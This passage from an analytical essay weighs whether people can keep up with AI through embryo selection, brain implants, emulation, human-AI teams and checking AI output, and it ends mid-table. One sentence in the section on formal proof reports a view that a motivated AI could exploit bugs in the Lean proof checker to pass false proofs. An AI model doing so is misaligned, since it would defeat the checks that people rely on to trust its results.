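Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that companies such as Herasight push parents into a competition that begins before birth. If children gained only by outranking one another, selecting embryos universally would be expensive and leave everyone's rank unchanged. But intelligence does more than raise a child's rank. Shulman and Bostrom described human capital as a major input to scientific progress, which can benefit people outside the competition.

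The law limits some of these methods. Nucleus restricts some of its services in India and the United Kingdom, where, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nucleus Genomics*, choosing embryos for certain characteristics is illegal. Such rules may be hard to enforce because parents can send their embryos' genetic data to a company abroad. Germline editing would be easier to stop because a clinic has to carry it out, and many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos.

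Public opposition to embryo selection seems to have weakened. *Iterated embryo selection* reports earlier surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF before 1978, when the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, greatly increased support. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) covers a study in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The surveys asked different questions, so the increase in support may be smaller than it looks.

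### The wait for a child to grow up

A child from an embryo selected today would be born in 2027 and, after a quick education, could begin research at 22, about 23 years from now. If AI kept improving at the rates measured so far, it would double many times during those 23 years:

| Measure | Time per doubling | Doublings in 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 17.7 years | 1.3 |
| AI time horizon, original estimate | 7 months | 39 |
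| AI time horizon, since 2023 | 129 days | 65 |
| Effective compute, growing tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 76 |
| AI time horizon, slowed tenfold from the original estimate | 70 months | 4 |

These figures are simple arithmetic and shouldn't be read as forecasts. After 39 doublings, a 12-hour time horizon would correspond to about 750 million years of continuous human work, which is meaningless as a prediction. The slowed case is easier to interpret, because four doublings would bring the horizon to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by the time the child started research.

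The child's genes are also fixed at conception. If companies develop a much better polygenic score in 2030, it won't help a child born in 2027, and parents who use it will have to wait more than 20 years for their own child to grow up. An AI company can replace its model several times a year. Repeated selection in cell culture could achieve many rounds of genetic improvement before a child is born, but the child would still take as long to grow up. If scientists needed ten years to solve the remaining problems, the first researchers born through this method would start work in about 2060.

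Adult editing is the only genetic method here that could produce better researchers without waiting for children to grow up, but scientists would still have to solve the delivery problem and test the treatment for safety. If that took ten years, AI time horizons would double 17 times before the first patients benefited, even at the original, slower growth rate.

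## Could brain-computer interfaces or brain emulation close the gap?

Surgeons can implant a brain-computer interface in an adult, which avoids the 20-year wait that comes with genetic selection. The best-known advocates of such implants think people fall behind AI mainly because the link between people and computers is slow, and that the implants would fix this.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argued in an August 2024 interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*) that phones and laptops already make people part machine, but that people can send them very little information. He said that a person communicates less than one bit a second, averaged over a whole day. For an AI system that can exchange terabits a second, he said, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree".

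An average of one bit a second is about right. At the typist's rate of five bits a word, someone would have to say or write about 17,000 words a day to reach it. But the average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not communicating, and a faster link wouldn't change that. In conversation, at 160 words a minute, they reach about 13 bits a second.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He now advises Subsense, a start-up developing an interface made of inhaled nanoparticles, which is still being tested on mice (Fortune, 2026).

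Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a merger for a different reason. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he predicted conflict if two species both wanted to be dominant, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He has since co-founded Merge Labs to build interfaces that reach far more of the brain than today's implants. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that such a device matters as much as AGI, because people will need a way to use AI to become more creative and understand more.

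### How an implant reads and writes signals

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. *The Merge*, Vance's article in LIFE magazine, describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carried more than a thousand electrodes (Kantrowitz, 2024).

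The software then has to turn pulses into words or movements. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how their system does this for speech:

1. The implant has 256 electrodes in the area that controls the muscles used for speaking. The system measures the voltage at each one 30,000 times a second.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, it counts the sharp voltage changes that indicate pulses and measures the strength of the signal. That gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all.
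3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate which of the 39 sounds of American English the person is trying to make.
4. A language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

The implant picks up the brain's instructions to the mouth and throat, and the language model uses patterns in English to help make up for noisy signals. The software doesn't need to decode the thought behind the sentence.

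Electrodes can also write to the brain by making nearby neurons fire. Neuralink is working on an implant that would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people some sight. Musk expects the vision to be low-resolution at first and eventually better than natural sight. But sending a picture to the visual cortex is much simpler than giving the brain an understanding of chemistry.

### The best results so far

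The participant in Card and colleagues' study is a man paralysed by ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with six or seven by his earlier methods, and rated 92 per cent of the sentences as at least mostly correct. When he read out set sentences, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, the speed rose to about 50 words a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent.

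Other implants let people type by attempting to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the participant who reached that speed started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and improved to 110 with practice. The design of the decoding software stayed the same, so much of the improvement probably came from the participant. That is encouraging for the advocates because it suggests that a brain can learn to use a new connection.

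| Method | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, typing (best of two participants) | 22 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 |
| Keyboard typing, average | 51 |
| Implant, everyday speech (one participant) | 56 |
| Implant, fastest speech result, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 |
| Keyboard typing, expert | 120 |
| Conversation | 160 |
| Reading | 240 |

The smartphone, conversation and 78-word figures come from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Mandarin is harder to place in the table because each character stands for a whole syllable. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that one woman reached about 110 characters a minute in silent speech, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The team has not yet published a paper.

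Some systems no longer need the user to attempt any movement. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes four participants who only had to think a sentence for it to appear on a screen. This spares people with paralysis a tiring effort, though they still have to put the thought into words.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits a second. Card and colleagues asked their participant to select squares from a 14-by-14 grid. Choosing one square out of 196 conveys about 7.6 bits (log₂ 196), so the participant's score of 2.9 bits a second amounts to a correct choice every 2.6 seconds. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and one of them exceeded 10 bits a second within a week. Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits a second.

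Paradromics, another implant company, advertises a much higher rate on its study page, at more than 200 bits a second. That figure comes from a benchmark test without a human participant. The test indicates how much information the hardware can pick up, not how much a person can deliberately send. Paradromics (2026) announced that in September 2026 its first human participant used the implant to speak in her own words.

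### From repair to enhancement

For someone who cannot move or speak, going from 7 words a minute to 56 is an enormous improvement. A healthy person would gain almost nothing from the same implant, because talking to a computer that transcribes speech is nearly three times as fast and requires no surgery. Carers must also spend about 20 minutes a day connecting Card and colleagues' participant to a cart of computers through wires that pass through his skin.

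Methods that avoid surgery are much less accurate. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, recorded the magnetic fields of healthy volunteers' brains while they typed. Their software got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average, and 18 per cent for the best participant, which is far less accurate than using the keyboard directly.

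Advocates regard repair as the first stage. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", since the same technology could eventually give people new abilities. Musk wants to give paralysed patients a faster link than healthy people have, and to consider implants for everyone else once thousands of people have used them for years with little risk. This order is sensible but will take time. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators allowed Neuralink in November to begin its first pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Just over 30 people had received the implant by then.

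Cursor control is the best evidence for a continuum, because an implant has already matched a healthy hand at it. But this does not show that implants can go far beyond a hand. The user still has to decide where to point, and if people choose their actions at about 10 bits a second, the fastest users may already be close to the brain's limit rather than the hardware's.

In 2024, Musk thought Neuralink might reach a megabit a second in five years. Its rate was 10 bits a second in January 2026, so reaching a megabit by August 2029 would take a 100,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every two and a half months.

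### Would a faster link make people more capable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the connection between brain and computer is what holds people back. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they point out that screens already bring the internet into people's brains, and that the visual system takes in words well. To help, an implant would therefore have to teach people faster than reading does. More data alone would not achieve this, because people have to fit new material in with their existing beliefs and skills.

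For brain-computer interfaces to close the gap, scientists would need to know the brain's "data format", or how it stores a belief, a skill or an experience. They are still far from working this out. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are also hard to beat as ways of sending instructions. Even if implants overcame these problems, an AI system could use the same improvements. A person might download experiences and control ten computers at once, but the AI could do this ten thousand times faster while controlling a million. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a partial understanding of the format might help AI researchers before biologists could work out the rest.

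Musk's partial answer about input is that many people listen to podcasts at one and a half or two times normal speed, so the brain can take in speech faster than people usually talk. But they do this without an implant, and a doubling is tiny compared with the gap Musk describes. He also accepts that putting a thought into a few words may help people find what is essential in it, and he expects that a faster link would make them more verbose.

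OpenAI, which has invested in Merge Labs, expects AI to interpret what a person intends from "limited and noisy signals" (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). This could make implants much more useful, but it weakens the case for greater bandwidth. If an AI system can work out what someone wants from a few faint signals, it can probably do so from a typed sentence too, and most of the extra ability would come from the AI.

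Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound to read much more of the brain than electrodes can. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain, whereas ultrasound can penetrate many centimetres and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. The company would use gene therapy to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound could detect their activity more clearly. Recordings from the whole brain might help scientists discover how it stores knowledge. But according to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and the material for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years.

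### Connecting neurons to other neurons

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests using implants to connect neurons to other neurons, as a way around the unknown format of the signals of thought. Engineers don't know how to write software that does something useful with these signals, but neurons can organise themselves when they connect with each other. An implant could join distant parts of one brain, adding to the long-range wiring that takes up much of its volume. It could also join two people's brains, letting them share some signals without first turning them into words.

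Brain-computer interfaces are limited by their number of connections. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. The estimate is a guess based on how the brain is wired, since nobody has tried it. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundredth as many connections, close to what current hardware offers, but Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether this would make either person much better at hard problems.

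According to the overview, current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so today's methods could not safely scale to millions of connections. Musk said that only about 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes in Neuralink's first patient were providing signals. Card and colleagues used a different type, and more than 90 per cent of their electrodes still detected pulses after 19 months. Their result shows that implants can last, but they used 256 electrodes, and a million would be about 4,000 times as many.

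None of these proposals answers the objection that an AI system could use a fast link better than a person could. Kurzweil's dates imply the same problem, because they put human-level machine intelligence 16 years before people merge with machines. Musk's fallback is that people might serve as a "source of will". He suggests that the reasoning part of the brain already works largely to satisfy the desires of a more primitive part, and that AI could work to satisfy both. People might be content with that arrangement, but it depends on AI being built to serve them, and they could state their wishes through a keyboard. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines, which may be true even if fusion would not be enough.

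### What brain emulation would involve

A brain emulation would do away with the link altogether by running the person's mind on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) defines emulations as programs that reproduce a brain's wiring and activity, the way its connections change over time, and the behaviour that results. Building one would take three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Researchers photograph thin slices of a preserved brain with electron microscopes and trace every neuron through the images. They also need recordings from living brains, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds.
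2. **Modelling.** They write equations for how each type of neuron behaves and how its connections change with experience, and adjust them to fit the recordings.
3. **Running.** A computer repeatedly updates the state of every neuron and connection, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of insect brains, but no one has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies this lack of data, rather than computers or algorithms, as the main obstacle to brain emulation. It considers faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, increasingly plausible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

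Larger brains would be much harder to map. Compared with a fruit fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human very roughly a million times as many. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

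A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. Multiplying the Wellcome figures for a mouse brain by 1,200 gives 120,000 years of work for one microscope and about $8 trillion to $25 trillion for checking. A real project would not work this way, and software that traces neurons reliably could remove most of the cost. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, now expects human brain emulation to happen, but probably not for a few decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to working directly on brain emulation.

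A perfect wiring diagram might still not be enough to emulate a brain. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know very little about processes lasting more than about five seconds, which thinking also requires. An emulation without these slower processes might respond to a question but be unable to learn from the answer.

AI may speed all of this up. But AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a few years would already do research better than people could, so emulations would probably still arrive after it. Partial success could also widen the gap, because learning more about the brain might help researchers build better AI. Benson-Tilsen considers this extremely dangerous, since the size of a skull would not limit software based on a brain.

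### Would an emulated person count?

The owner of a working emulation could copy it or speed it up like any other software, though running it would be expensive at first. Lawrence roughly estimates that simulating a brain takes 10^18 operations a second, as many as 100 million of the desktop computers in his comparison can perform. Running the emulation a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as much computing power. Later, its thinking could grow as more computing power became available.

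Whether this means humanity has kept pace depends partly on what makes someone the same person. If memories, character and ways of thinking are what matter, an emulation that preserves them is a human being on different hardware, and its achievements are human achievements. If a living body is essential, the emulation is a machine modelled on someone. The Nation (2026) is hostile to the wider expectation in Silicon Valley that digital beings will succeed biological humans, describing it as an orthodox religious belief.

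Speed and copying are problems even for the more generous view. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and might end up with little in common with the person who was scanned. Deliberate improvements could change it further. Benson-Tilsen worries especially about values, because the parts of the brain most involved in them are more varied and harder to model than the cortex, and engineers might fill gaps in the model with whatever made the program work. A million copies of one physicist would also lack variety, as copies of an AI model do.

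Emulations would also have to compete with AI systems that don't copy a brain. Simulating individual neurons is probably an inefficient way to produce good reasoning, so the same computers might do more with ordinary AI. Engineers could close that efficiency gap by simplifying the emulation, but they would risk removing whatever made it human.

Scanning a person's brain would not make that person any smarter. If the scan required a preserved brain, they would be dead. If a future method left them alive, they would think at the same speed as before, while their copy would soon know far more than they did. People without an emulation would be as far behind the copies as behind any other fast machine.

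## Do people keep pace when they work with AI?

People can work with an AI model without getting an implant or waiting 20 years for the benefit. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have always become more capable through knowledge and tools. Human brains have changed little since prehistory, but what people can do has increased enormously. AI is one more tool, so comparing an AI system with an unaided brain leaves out most of what makes people capable.

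Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that progress in AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance. A better model might forecast elections more accurately, but research done with it might also teach human forecasters to do better.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers have left people far behind at chess. They expect this to happen in relatively few real tasks, because few let a machine turn raw computation into a decisive advantage as chess does. In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the computational limits that hold people back in chess from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking helps most with computational limits.

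Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant unaided brains. They think a well-trained team with simple tools can already come close to the highest accuracy that the available data allows.

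This reply depends on how much room for improvement each task leaves, which is an empirical question. Whether tools count as part of a person's ability depends on how we define ability. The usual view is that a calculator merely assists its user, but Erler and Müller note that this could be challenged by the "extended mind" thesis, which holds that a tool can be part of its user's mind.

### When would people be obsolete?

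Genewein and colleagues agree that tools, education and textbooks make human performance "a moving target". They point out that without a fixed human baseline, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, they compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using only the technology of 2010.

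They also consider a "human obsolescence" test. People are obsolete when an AI system alone performs virtually the same as the system working with a large group of people. For a single task, the test amounts to a subtraction:

human contribution = score of people and AI together − score of AI alone

Most studies of AI assistance measure how much better people do with AI than without it. That difference can be large even when people add nothing to the AI's work or make it worse, so it doesn't show whether they keep pace.

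Genewein and colleagues chose not to define superintelligence as obsolescence, partly because that may set a much higher bar if people can use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. They also think the term is misleading, because even a system that needed no help with thinking would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

### What happened in chess

Chess has already gone through most of this process. In 1998, the year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that the amateurs' method of working with the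 computers had mattered more than chess skill or computing power.

As chess programs improved, people had fewer of the programs' mistakes to correct. The advantage of adding human help had become small or doubtful by the mid-2010s, though no single match marks the point at which it ended. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. A player who could reliably improve on the programs should win more often than that, although the draws could hide a small human contribution, because perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway.

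In chess, people therefore clearly added strength to human-AI teams for between one and two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that chess is the exception, so evidence from other work matters more.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

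When people were better at the task than the AI system, the two together scored 0.46 SDs higher than people alone, but when the AI system was better, they scored 0.54 SDs lower than the AI system alone. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images, although only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating content. The experiments mostly used systems far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about whether people or AI systems are ahead now.

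Two of the experiments show the pattern, and a later trial with doctors shows it more starkly:

| Task, with scores in per cent | People alone | AI alone | Together | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | +17 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 74 | 92 | 76 | −16 |

The medical figures come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and half had only those sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, but the doctors who could use it often didn't follow its diagnoses.

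A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care after a diagnosis. Those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public did worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Language models given the full descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. This was partly because people left out important details when they described the case to the models.

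Studies of forecasting and coding usually lack the AI-alone comparison that the obsolescence test requires. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that a language model made 991 people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate, which shows only that the model helped them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, but the trial gives reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how well they work with AI.

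As an AI system improves, people have fewer mistakes to correct and need much better judgment about when to intervene. Suppose a system answers 92 cases in 100 correctly, and a doctor spots and corrects half of its eight mistakes. That gains four cases, but if the doctor also overrules more than four of the 92 correct answers, the pair does worse than the system alone. If the system improves to 99 in 100, correcting half its mistakes gains only half a case per 100 on average, so the pair does worse if the doctor overrules more than about one correct answer in 200.

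A person who never overruled the AI would do at least as well as the AI alone, so a negative score in these experiments is evidence that people worked badly with it. Training and better-designed tools might fix this, for example by having the AI ask for details that patients leave out. Better methods could turn a loss into a small gain, but the possible gain shrinks as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

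### Two mathematical results from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by no more than roughly the square root of n. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

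Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since student days and worked on it with Claude. In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge was already trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the search to a full-scale setting that resembled it. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof repeats a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested repeating it √X times for a sum of length X. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

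Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude supplied much of the hardest mathematics. Parts of the argument lie outside Alpöge's expertise. We can't tell from one success whether Claude needed the guidance, because the obsolescence test would require a comparable attempt without Alpöge.

Other results from the same autumn suggest that AI often needs less help. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day. Genewein and colleagues describe AI generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, which gives an expert little opportunity to steer each one as Alpöge did.

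Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song say more explicitly how little they contributed to the ideas in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. In a linear-time algorithm, the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had one that made random choices. The best method without randomness was slower than linear by a factor that grows so slowly it hardly matters in practice. Closing that gap had been an open problem for decades.

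Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem. He also quotes the three researchers' statement that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers carefully verified its argument, then simplified and clarified it.

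How much people contributed here depends on the goal. They added very little to finding the algorithm, but the three researchers did valuable work in giving others a proof they could read and trust. An AI system might do that work too, but the three chose to do it themselves, and it took human time.

These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few tasks resemble chess. Mathematics has no fixed board, and until recently it was a standard example of work that required human insight. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. But like chess, mathematics has a clear test of success, which lets a machine try many approaches and discard those that fail. Predicting an election offers far fewer chances to learn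 from failure, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about forecasting.

### Cheap output and slow checking

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarises *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper by the economist Christian Catalini that models the cost of automating work and the cost of having people check it. The cost of automation is falling fast, while the cost of checking stays high because biology limits how quickly people can read and judge. Catalini calls the growing difference between what AI can do and what people can verify the "Measurability Gap".

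Suppose an AI system writes a legal report for $100 and a lawyer charges $100 to check it. If the AI's cost falls fourfold a year, the conservative rate given earlier for a fixed job, then after three years the report costs $1.56 and the check still costs $100. The total has only about halved, from $200 to $101.56, and further progress in AI can hardly reduce it. A firm that skips the check would have paid half as much as one that doesn't at the start, but after three years it pays about a sixty-fifth as much.

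The temptation to skip checking therefore grows as AI gets cheaper. Catalini warns that firms will use agents that do well on visible measures, such as speed or volume, without properly verifying their work. The firm keeps the savings while much of the risk falls on others. Unverified work would build up and use resources while producing little of value, a result Catalini calls a "hollow economy".

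People don't always have to check everything, so the limit is less strict than it looks. If a reviewer examines 300 reports chosen at random and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, whether the firm produced a thousand reports or a million. Sampling works well when errors are common enough to find and none is disastrous. It is little use for drug doses or bridge designs, where one mistake can kill, and it fails if the reviewer can't recognise an error.

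### Can machines do the checking?

A second AI system can check reports as fast as the first writes them. Suppose 5 per cent of reports contain an error and the checker misses one error in ten. If its failures are unrelated to the writer's, 0.5 per cent of reports will still contain an error after checking. But two models trained on similar data tend to find the same things difficult, so the checker may miss more of the writer's errors. If it misses half, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent. AI checkers can greatly reduce the human work, but someone still has to measure how often they miss errors.

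Computer-verified proof is more reliable. Mathematicians write the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could check by reading. Yates notes that verifying a major proof usually takes months, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed Alpöge's proof the next day.

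People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted, and they have to trust the checking program. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that bugs in Lean have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. So far, though, as of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no Lean-certified AI result that had needed a retraction, while several uncertified ones had.

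Formal proof removes the bottleneck only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. Programmers can sometimes do this for software, but a doctor cannot specify in Lean what makes a treatment right for a particular patient, and a company cannot do so for a marketing plan. In these cases, people have to check by waiting for results or relying on someone's judgment.

Certifying a proof also doesn't make anyone understand it. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One was of the Unique Games Conjecture. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that result for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had Astra piece together basic claims scattered across it. AI can therefore speed up understanding too, but Aaronson still expects people to need years to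 absorb the Riemann proof. Engineers can use a certified theorem without understanding it, but human mathematicians who want to build on its ideas have to learn them first, and AI systems can carry on without waiting for them.

### What is left for people to do

Narayanan predicts in his slides that most work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. Catalini similarly proposes that people set the goal, machines carry out the work, and human experts certify the result. Both arrangements leave people at the beginning and end of the process, and they may no longer follow the steps in between.

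Choosing goals is the most lasting of these roles, because it depends on what people want. A patient deciding between a longer life and a more comfortable one doesn't need to out-think a machine. But this part of the work doesn't grow with AI's abilities, and it can take very little time. If an AI had resolved the Riemann hypothesis in response to a one-line request, a person would still have chosen the goal, just by writing that line.

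People also stay in the process because someone has to answer for a wrong diagnosis or a collapsed building. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini expects companies to increasingly sell their willingness to bear that risk. Signing off on work makes a person liable for it but doesn't make it more accurate. The signer may be able to judge a system only by its past record, as an insurer judges a driver.

Radiology shows that demand for people can outlast their advantage at a job's central task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. According to Prospect, by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. Narayanan adds that the profession's projected growth does not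 seem to come from any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. This supports the view that people will stay employed longer than the technology alone would suggest, but it is much weaker evidence that their thinking keeps pace with AI.

Local knowledge improves the answer. A nurse may know that a patient never takes tablets at work, and an engineer may know which customer will complain about a change. An AI system without that information can reason correctly and still give bad advice. People have this advantage because nobody has written the information down. As the rest of the work gets cheaper, employers have more reason to record that information and give the AI system access to it.

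## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills and their reasons to learn?

People can improve on an AI system's work only if they know enough to direct it and notice its mistakes. They mostly gain that knowledge by doing the work themselves, which AI lets them avoid. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool *cognitive offloading*. If offloading to AI makes people learn less, their unaided ability could fall while AI improves.

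### What happens when people learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. They also weren't significantly faster, although they all finished and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

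The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. People need this skill to check code that AI has written.

Scores in the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
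| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

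*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers ran three trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

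| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
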